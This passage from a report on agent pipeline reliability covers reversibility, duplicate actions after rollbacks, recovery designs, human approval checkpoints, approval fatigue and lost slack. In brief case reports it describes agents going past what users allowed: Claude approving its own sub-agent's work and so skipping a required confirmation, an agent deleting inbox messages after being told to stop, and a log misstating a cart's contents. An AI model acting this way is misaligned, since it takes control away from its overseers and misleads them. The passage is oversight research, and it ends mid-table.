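*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into five tiers by how far they can be undone. The examples here are from the wholesaler.

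| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact reverse exists | Changing a price in the table |
| A reverse exists while some condition holds | Accepting an order that has not yet left the warehouse |
| Another action offsets it at a loss | Delivering an order that the customer can return for a refund |
| It uses something up for good | Redeeming a single-use discount code |
| It takes effect outside the system | Sending an email |

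In this scheme, a series of actions is only as reversible as its least reversible step, so the email stage makes the whole price chain irreversible.

Kang and colleagues built a program that blocks any action that can't be undone well enough. They tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and it often fell for the stronger models. The score doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so the program may have been more useful than these figures suggest. But many ordinary business actions can't be fully undone, and an agent that avoids them all will leave work unfinished.

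### Effects that cannot be recalled

Engineers call the difficulty with the emails the output-commit problem. Restoring a program's state does not recall what it has already sent to the outside world. If the program then repeats its work, it may send everything twice. The usual protection is to give each request a unique reference. A bank that receives the same reference again recognises the duplicate and does not pay again.

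This protection assumes that the restored program will repeat its request exactly, but an agent's model writes the request anew. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent paying someone $500. The agent makes up a payment reference, and the bank transfers the money. A service that should confirm receipt then returns a garbled reply, the agent crashes, and the harness restores a snapshot from before the payment. The agent doesn't remember paying, so it tries again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and the recipient ends up with $1,000.

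The restore and the duplicate check both worked as designed but combined badly, as the cautious rules did in the proof search. Setting the model's randomness to zero would not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues reproduced the problem with a coding agent and a simulated bank. A duplicate occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They placed the snapshot just before the irreversible action, so the test shows that restoring can cause duplicates but not how often it does in ordinary use.

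They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. CrewAI users had reported duplicate emails, and n8n users had reported repeated charges. In the programming tool Cursor, undoing one agent's work could also reverse the work of unrelated agents, so the rollback itself could spread the fault.

The proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, is a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record. It ignores details that normally change, such as references and times, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the two calls mean the same thing, the program returns the recorded reply without paying again. If they differ, it blocks the new call until someone explicitly starts a separate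 branch of work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues have not yet implemented it, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes. For example, it might mistake a genuine second payment of $500 to the same person for a repeat.

An action can also happen twice without any restore. If a tool does what the agent asked but its reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows, including payments, database changes and messages. Without the fault, two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5 percent of runs. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with a lost reply, the models recovered in only 46.7 percent. Tests with commercial models also found a gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

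Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.3 percent of trials. Giving each request a reference that stayed the same across retries reduced this only to 45.4 percent, because most servers did not check the reference. In the three workflows where the server did check it, the agents always recovered and caused no duplicates. In five others, every trial produced a duplicate. The references therefore work only if the company receiving the request supports them.

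Some actions are safe to repeat anyway. Writing "$36" into the price table twice leaves the same price, but applying "raise by 5 percent" twice raises the price twice. The wholesaler should therefore have its agents write final prices. For other actions, the harness could build the reference from the supplier's notice number and the product code, so that the model's wording doesn't affect it. If it used the product code and the date instead, a correction arriving the same day would look like a duplicate, and the shop would keep the wrong price.

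### What four designs can undo

Four recent designs handle recovery in different kinds of work. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) covers travel bookings, *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers the repair of cloud services, and *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that edit files. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a school that buys a laptop.

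| Design | What it can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Bookings, by cancelling them | Cancellation fees |
| STRATUS | Changes to the resources a cloud platform manages | Effects outside the platform |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and the files in its workspace | Network requests and changes in outside services |
| Exact checking | Nothing, but it determines whether a restore or merge is safe | Approvals and payments already authorised |

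SagaLLM adapts the saga, a method from database research that pairs each step with a compensating action. Suppose a trip needs a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, then plans again. Each booking is real until the system cancels it, and by then other people may have acted on it. For example, the Berlin hotel might have turned away another guest.

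Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems and described the results case by case. In one, a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner. Claude 3.7 alone made a new plan that left a turkey unattended in the oven and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, both of which the instructions ruled out. SagaLLM stored such constraints separately and had other agents check the plan against them. This supports keeping constraints outside a model's context, but the dinner problem did not test whether cancelling real bookings works. Kang and colleagues tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensating actions in their customer service simulation, and it raised the average task score in 7 of 18 combinations.

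STRATUS addresses the danger Hochstein described, that an on-call agent could make an outage worse. Only one agent at a time may change the system. Before a repair, STRATUS records the system's state and how severe the problem is, based on alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. Each repair can use at most 20 commands. If the problem is more severe afterwards, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

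STRATUS lets a repair raise the severity temporarily, as long as it ends no higher than it started. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, faulty software raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and returns the severity to 15. If every undo is exact, no completed repair can leave the severity above its starting level. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

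Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the system with GPT-4o on 13 simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Repeated attempts helped much more when each one started from a clean state. They took eleven times as long as a single attempt, but undoing failed repairs made them faster and slightly cheaper than retrying without undoing. The sample is small, and the result from a second set of 18 failures is less convincing. STRATUS repaired nine of them, but eight of those repairs worked by restarting parts of the system, which cleared the planted faults but would not clear many real ones.

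The guarantee also applies only to what other agents see before and after a repair. Customers could still notice the problem while the severity was at 30, and undoing the repair would not recover their failed requests.

AgentRewind takes matching snapshots of the agent's context and its files. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point of its choice with a short summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent.

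In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that continued after this mistake could not recreate them exactly. One that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before cataloguing and met every requirement.

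Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring none of it. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the context but not the files, the success rate was 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for agents that never rewound. After such a rewind, the agent's context describes an earlier stage of the work, but its files still contain later changes. The price chain had a similar mismatch when the checking agent held an old copy of the notice.

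The large gain may be partly due to the choice of tasks, many of which involve steps that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. Agents in the main test also got feedback from a program on which requirement they had failed to meet, whereas the wholesaler's agents would have no such program to flag a wrong price.

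A restored or separately developed state may also have to be merged with work done in the meantime. In Zheng, Song and colleagues' example, an agent takes a snapshot, obtains the school's one-time approval to buy a laptop and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the snapshot to look at a second supplier and merges the results into its current work. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well.

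To prevent this, the system keeps a record that the agent can't alter. The record must show which calls refer to the same action, so that a repeated request to approve purchase 42 does not count as a new purchase. Before a restore or merge, a program works out every order in which the remaining calls could complete the task within the rules. It then removes any order that could make a still-required result unreachable. The agent may follow any order that is left. If there are none, the program blocks the change and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

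The program can detect conflicts that are easy to miss, and it does so before any agent acts. Suppose a software company requires approval before a normal release, but lets an emergency release go out first and requires a report afterwards. Each procedure is safe alone, but they conflict if one workflow has to keep both options open and they share a single release step. Releasing before approval makes the normal procedure impossible, and forbidding that makes the emergency procedure impossible.

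This directly answers Perrow's worry about unanticipated interactions, and computer-checked proofs cover the core of the method. But the method applies only to calls and rules that someone has written down, and only if every call passes through the system. If an employee phones the second supplier and orders a laptop, the order won't appear in the record.

### Faults that come back after a restore

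A restored agent may make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in the 95 failed runs where they had traced each fault's origin.

| Result of restoring the agent's own state | Runs |
|---|---|
| It would have been enough | 35 |
| The agent would have repeated a faulty plan, task description or stopping rule | 56 |
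| Wrong information would have remained in state shared with others | 4 |

Claude made these judgements from the written records, and nobody restored the agents and ran them again. Some agents might have chosen a better plan the second time, since a model's output varies. In 92 of the runs, the agents had changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so there was little that a restore would have failed to undo. But in the run where an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", restoring the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

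Suppose the wholesaler has told the reading agent that suppliers always quote prices per box, and one supplier starts quoting them per case. Restoring the table removes the wrong price, but the next run will enter it again unless the wholesaler also changes the agent's instructions.

An agent that knows why it failed is more likely to succeed when it tries again. Without the summary of the failed attempt, AgentRewind's success rate dropped from 87.8 to 51.2 percent. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one in two ways. Agents that could only carry on completed 8 percent of the tasks. Agents that could rewind and had a summary completed 30 percent, so most of their runs still failed.

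The summary must not contain claims that the restore has made false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates lasting knowledge from statements about the abandoned attempt. At the wholesaler, "this supplier quotes prices per case" stays true after a rollback, but "the table now shows the right price" may no longer be true. In the paper's system, a reviewer decides when to go back, so the system does not depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. The system then looks for the latest snapshot that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible. It improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

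Wrong information can also survive in places that nobody thinks to restore. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it, and they warn that information from a deleted record can remain in material derived from it. If an agent at the wholesaler has noted that glasses now cost $3, restoring the price table leaves the note in place, and the agent may quote the wrong price to a customer next week.

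### When a tighter link is safer

Holding a change in a sandbox gives people time to find a mistake, but the facts behind the change may shift in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues ran a live test of this problem in their commit-gate study, which compared verifiers with shared and independent data. They tried eight ways of checking proposed changes to a real database, each in the same 216 episodes. In 36 of these, another program changed the database after the last check but before the action, for example by withdrawing an approval.

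The verifiers had read their evidence before the change, so every arrangement that relied on them alone allowed the same 12 unsafe actions. The remedy was to put the check and the write into one transaction, a group of database steps that take effect together with no other change in between. The table shows six of the eight arrangements. The partial check covered technical conditions but not approvals.

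| Arrangement | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two verifiers with shared data | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two verifiers, one with independent data | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial check before the write | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial check in the same transaction | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Full check in the same transaction | 0% | 81.0% |

The full check was the only arrangement with no unsafe actions, and it completed about twice as many tasks as the verifiers with independent data. Its database checks took milliseconds, while a pair of verifiers typically took about six seconds, including loading their models.

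In this case, tighter coupling made the system safer. Perrow values slack because it gives people time to intervene, but slack between a check and the action it permits can make the check worthless, as in the AWS outage, where a delayed program relied on an outdated check. A designer can keep the time to intervene without this risk by putting any waiting time before the final check and leaving no gap after it.

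The researchers deliberately timed the changes to fall into the gap, so 36 in 216 doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. They used a local database with one competing program, and a service spread over many machines would be harder to protect. The small advantage of moving the partial check into the transaction could be due to chance. The result for the full check is more convincing because the database rules out a change in between, but a full check is possible only when the database can test every condition that matters.

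The live test also included lost replies. The agents' requests carried fixed references that the service checked, and none of 96 repeated requests had a duplicate effect.

The wholesaler could use the same method for its price table. It would register every notice in the database on arrival, and a new price would be accepted only if it matched the latest registered notice for that product. When the checking agent's old copy led the updating agent to write $3, the database would have rejected the change because the correction had already arrived. If the correction were still unread in the inbox, it would not be registered, and the database would accept the old price.

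The rule also can't cover the web shop if another company runs it, because the two systems don't share a transaction. The publishing agent would have to reread the table immediately before each change, and the table could still change in the short time between the two steps. For the emails, the company could hold each message until the next morning and have the harness check the prices in it against the table just before sending. Customers would then receive any correction that arrived overnight instead of the mistake.

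## Do human checkpoints stop a fault in time?

Holding the wholesaler's emails until the next morning gives people time to find a mistake, even if nobody has to approve them. A human checkpoint, where the pipeline waits for a person's decision, adds that person's judgement to the delay. Either the delay or the judgement can stop a fault when the other fails.

### Delay and judgement

Suppose an employee has to approve every price before it reaches the shop. At 9:00 a supplier's notice arrives with a price of $3 instead of $36, but the employee is in a meeting until 10:00. At 9:40 the supplier sends a correction, the updating agent changes the price to $36, and the wrong price never reaches the shop. The employee had not yet looked at the price, so a timer imposing the same delay would have worked just as well. In Perrow's terms, the wait loosened the coupling between the price table and the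 shop.

If no correction arrives, stopping the fault depends on the employee's judgement. An employee who sees the old price next to the new one will probably question a $3 box of glasses, but one who sees only "Publish 40 price changes?" can't spot the error. If the reading agent has entered $38 instead of $36, the employee has to open the notice to find out. An employee who clicks "approve" within two seconds hasn't judged the changes or delayed them long enough to help. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no time for a correction to arrive or for a person to judge the action.

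Holding price increases for approval also delays the correct ones, and the shop keeps selling at the old price in the meantime. The facts behind an approval can change while the action waits, so the database still needs its own final check after the person has agreed.

### How approvals pile up

Suppose a reviewer takes a minute per action on average, and so can handle 60 an hour. If actions arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly a minute, 59 actions an hour would cause no waiting. In practice, both the intervals and the review times vary. In the standard model, which treats both as random, the average time from an action's arrival to the decision is 60 ÷ (60 − arrivals per hour) minutes.

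| Actions arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to clear an action |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | The backlog grows without limit |

Going from 30 to 54 actions increases the reviewer's work by 80%, but each action takes five times as long to get through review. This is because the reviewer can't use idle time in quiet minutes to review actions that haven't arrived yet.

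Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The table assumes c² is 1, so at 54 actions an hour an action waits 9 minutes and then takes 1 minute to review, for a total of 10 minutes. If most reviews took seconds and a few took very long, c² might be 4, and the wait would be 22.5 minutes even if the average review still took one minute.

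A reviewer with a 10-minute queue can shorten it by checking less. Cutting the average review from 60 to 45 seconds raises capacity to 80 actions an hour, and each action then clears in 2.3 minutes. If a program instead approves half the actions without review, the rest clear in 1.8 minutes. People notice the faster work before any missed faults come to light.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the rational response to a growing queue is to let more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and to spend less time even on the risky items that still get a check, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. Missed errors then return to the same reviewers as extra work. At the wholesaler, a missed $3 price might mean 15 orders to sort out. Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results from equations and did not observe reviewers.

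A designer can decide in advance what the system will do when the review queue overflows. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, offers a choice of adding staff, sending fewer kinds of action to people for review, or refusing actions by default. Refusal keeps wrong prices out of the shop but also blocks corrections. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents once the load exceeds it, so the reviewer does not have to hurry.

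### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not be in a good position to judge. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator. In a talk covered by InfoQ (2025), the engineer Michelle Brush said that automating part of a job makes the rest harder for people.

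J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, went through Bainbridge's points in his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, published in 2026. He explains that manual skills fade when people don't use them, and that people need to know a system well to work out what to do when it fails in a new way. The first people to supervise an automated system can rely on skills from doing the work by hand, but their successors never acquire them. For example, an employee who used to type in the wholesaler's prices may remember which suppliers quote by the case, but someone hired after the agents took over probably won't know.

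Speed is another difficulty, because a person can't recheck every decision at the pace of the automation and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as a price of $38 does. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Reed gives the example of an autopilot that corrects for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that suddenly veers to one side.

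Perrow observed that operators of complex systems have to infer what is happening from indirect signs, and an agent's log is one such sign. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), describes a participant supervising an agent that was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but could have seen in the browser that the cart held only two.

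Requests for approval can be just as indirect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to go through automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information. In the paper's example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

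Reed thinks AI makes some of the ironies worse. An engineer can usually trace the steps of an ordinary script afterwards, but may not be able to trace a language model's. People also judge a colleague's advice partly by how sure the colleague sounds, and models sound confident whether they are right or wrong. Reed cites an experiment in which nurses did 53 to 67 percent better with AI predictions when these were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Relying on a system's advice instead of checking it is called automation bias.

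A checkpoint can also disappear if it exists only as an instruction. In one of Reed's cases, a user asked Claude to add a translation to a program and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then itself approved that agent's work. The harness should hold the action until it receives the person's answer through a channel the agents can't use.

### What approval rates show

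People who receive many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

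A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were fine. And users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a fault. But people do say they check less. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. About a third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permissions over time, 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. These answers may understate the problem, because people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

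Many users no longer answer permission requests one by one. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Users also approve more automatically as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users auto-approve everything in about 20 percent of their sessions. For users with at least 750 sessions, the share is above 40 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same Anthropic study.

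In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers. A model now checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

### How often people catch planted faults

Four recent experiments tested reviewers with faults that the researchers had planted.

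Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

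In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but an earlier step has copied the raw invoices into a report. The agent now asks to send this report to the auditor, and the recipient and file name both look right.

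Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Experiment | What reviewers saw | How common the faults were | Faults stopped |
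|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | Finished code that passed basic checks | One task in three | 27.8% |
| The same, second round | The same | One task in three | 51.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | A short description | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| The same, fullest display | The instructions, the history and the combined effect | Half of requests | 75.8% |
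| Yan, approval of every action | A plain description of each action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

Reviewers did worst where faults were rarest, and faults are probably rare in a working pipeline. The tasks differed too much to tell how much of the gap was due to rarity. Anthropic's testers also had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. But their attention clearly fell with repetition. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

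Automatic review stopped 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6 percent. Anthropic makes the product, and these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Often it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

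Reviewers catch many more bad requests when they can see the full record. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55.0 percent of the bad requests when they saw a short description, and 32.5 percent when they also saw the original instructions and a complete log. With a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2 percent, though the difference between this display and the log could be due to chance. When the fault depended on a chain of several steps, the linked display did no better than the log.

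Decisions also took longer with the fuller display, a median of 33.2 seconds compared with 16.3 for the short description, so one person could review only about half as many actions. A company that uses the fuller display to improve its reviewers' judgement may therefore need more reviewers.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had trouble finding the right evidence. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed only 28 of the defects. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Of the participants who missed a defect, 79 percent rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after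 a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, although this second group had only six people.

A better display can also create false confidence. In the last of three small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one.

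A company can test its own reviewers by putting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

### Where to put the person

Where a human checkpoint sits determines how far a fault can travel before anyone has a chance to see it. The table shows this for a dropped digit in the price chain, assuming the person at the checkpoint recognises the error.

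| Placement | How far the $3 price gets |
|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The reading agent's output |
| Approval before irreversible commits | The price table, which the company can restore |
| Review of samples afterwards | The shop and the customers' inboxes |
| A person who can interrupt | Wherever it is when the person notices |

If people approve every action, nobody has to predict which one will matter. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment, where few companies would have thought to put a checkpoint. Requiring approval for every action also stopped the most unwanted actions of the three designs Yan tested. But Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and Anthropic's results suggest that most faults would get through if people had to make dozens or hundreds.

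Checking every few steps is a compromise. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo faulty work. They had 48 people supervise agents that made planted mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, saved almost nothing when it came in the middle, and added 4.5 percent when it came late. This favours early checks, since faults in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied usually began in the first fifth of the run. But redoing work takes only time, and a late mistake that reaches customers may do much more harm.

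Requiring approval only before irreversible commits focuses the person's attention on the point where a fault would leave the company's control. The queue stays short, and the company can repair whatever goes wrong earlier. Whether people judge better when they have fewer decisions is less clear. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants stopped 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group asked to approve every action. A third group wrote their own rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81 percent of them, and stopped only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Some approvals may have reflected what people wanted. For example, all 31 members of this group who were asked to let the agent call the airport about their flight agreed.

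This placement also requires someone to know which actions are irreversible. When Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, a rule against a whole category failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in it. The fault may also lie many steps before the commit, as the raw invoices did in the auditor's report. At the wholesaler, the request to publish a price should therefore show the supplier's notice as well as the number in the table.

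Reviewing samples afterwards lets the pipeline run at full speed and gives the reviewer time to think. It can't recall a sent email, but it can stop a fault from repeating. Suppose the reading agent misreads every notice from one supplier, and an employee checks a random tenth of all price changes. On average, ten wrong prices will have gone out by the time one is sampled, or twenty by the time one is caught if the employee recognises only half of them. None of the four experiments tested sampling, so its effect on how far a fault travels has so far been calculated but not measured. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3 percent of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished.

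When a person can interrupt a pipeline instead of approving its actions, no work waits in a queue, and the person can react to trouble that no rule anticipated. Experienced users seem to prefer this. As they approve more sessions automatically, they also interrupt more, and their interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 percent, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. But someone has to be watching, and the pipeline has to be slow enough for them to react. Bainbridge's argument suggests that people watch poorly when little goes wrong. Reed advises engineers to look for ways to slow automation down when time matters, so that responders have time to think.

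The interruption also has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and carried on after being told to stop. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools rather than send it a message.

The wholesaler could combine several of these. An employee would approve only price changes of more than 30 percent, before they reach the shop, with the old price and the notice on the same screen. If 54 changes arrive in an hour, six of them that large, and each takes a minute to review, one person will clear each in just over a minute on average after it arrives. The other 48 would go straight to the shop, and the employee would check a few of them against their notices that afternoon, before the emails go out. If a $36 box were mispriced at $38, the error would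 still reach the shop and, unless the employee checked that change, the customers' inboxes the next morning.

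## What happens when cost and speed pressure remove slack?

An employee who checks a few small price changes every afternoon may catch a mistake before the emails go out, but only while there is time for the checks. If the wholesaler takes on twenty new suppliers without hiring anyone, it will probably drop these checks first, because doing so saves an hour's work a day and has no visible effect. The shop still shows prices and the emails still go out.

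### Kinds of slack

Slack is spare time, capacity or resources that let a system absorb a disturbance. Perrow lists it as a feature of loose coupling, so a pipeline that loses its slack becomes more tightly coupled even if its agents and links stay the same.

| Kind of slack | At the wholesaler | What it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Emails go out the next morning | A mistake that someone corrects overnight |
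| Spare tokens and compute | The checking agent can afford to reread a long notice | A notice that is hard to read |
| A queue | Notices wait in the inbox | Fifty notices in one hour |
| A rate limit | The agents may change at most 100 prices an hour | An agent that starts rewriting the whole table |
| Staged release | A new price first goes to one customer in twenty | A wrong price that those customers report |
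| Spare staff | A second employee knows the suppliers | Illness, or two problems at once |
| An alternative supplier | The harness can switch to another company's model | An outage at the first company |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and model companies usually charge by the token. A rate limit keeps one faulty agent from using up the capacity that everything else needs, though it isn't itself a spare resource.

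### Why slack disappears

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) explains the loss of slack without assuming that anyone is reckless. It describes people at work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push people away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and people move away from unacceptable workload by saving themselves effort. Both movements lead towards the accident boundary. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is (Surfing Complexity, *Transgressing the boundaries*, 2021), so people can cross it while believing they are still safe.

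Extra layers of protection make this drift harder to notice. When a system has several defences, dropping one has no immediate effect, and whether it is safe to drop depends on what other people have already dropped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about passenger numbers, schedules, crew working patterns and the choice of harbour. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save costs in their own area, and none could see the whole picture.

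The same could happen at the wholesaler. One engineer shortens the reading agent's instructions, expecting the checking agent to catch any mistakes. Another moves the checking agent to a cheaper model because an employee reviews the results. The employee stops reviewing small changes because two agents have already looked at them. Each decision would be reasonable if the other two people had changed nothing.

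Rasmussen concluded that if one trigger for such an accident is prevented, another will usually set it off later. That is hard to test, because nobody can rerun a shipping company's history. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift he described. The simulation shows that his account is consistent, but it starts from his assumptions, so it can't show that real companies behave this way.

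In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel, another safety researcher, describes a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People have limited time and effort to divide between preparing a task and doing it, so they can't maximise both. When output matters most, they prepare less. Hollnagel adds that a machine makes this trade-off only if its designers have built it in. In a pipeline, the trade-off may be set by a single number in a settings file, such as a limit of 2,000 tokens per check. That limit applies to every notice, whereas an employee can spend longer on one that looks odd.

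Hochstein applies the trade-off to coding agents in Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor*. Engineers use these agents to finish sooner, so there would be little point if reviewing the code took as long as writing it. At first they review it sceptically. Then they learn to concentrate on the places where the agent tends to go wrong, which works until a fault somewhere else contributes to an outage. Their managers remind them to be careful, but Hochstein expects this to achieve nothing because the pressure to finish quickly hasn't changed. He offers no data, but his argument fits Anthropic's finding that testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

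Improvements don't necessarily restore slack either, because people may overcompensate, as Sagan warned. Rasmussen gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Suppose a new model halves the time it takes to read a supplier's notice. The wholesaler could have every notice read twice or handle twice as many. Handling twice as many brings in more money but leaves the company with no more slack than before.

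A company's metrics can encourage that choice. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's senior engineers acknowledge that parts of the company have tracked how many tokens engineers use and how many code changes they make. They warn that turning these measures into targets could raise costs and make software more complex, but report that the measures have so far correlated well with the results that matter.

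### Six ways to save time or money

Slack in software often disappears through changes that look like ordinary improvements. The savings in this table are examples.

| Change | What it saves | What buffer it removes |
|---|---|---|
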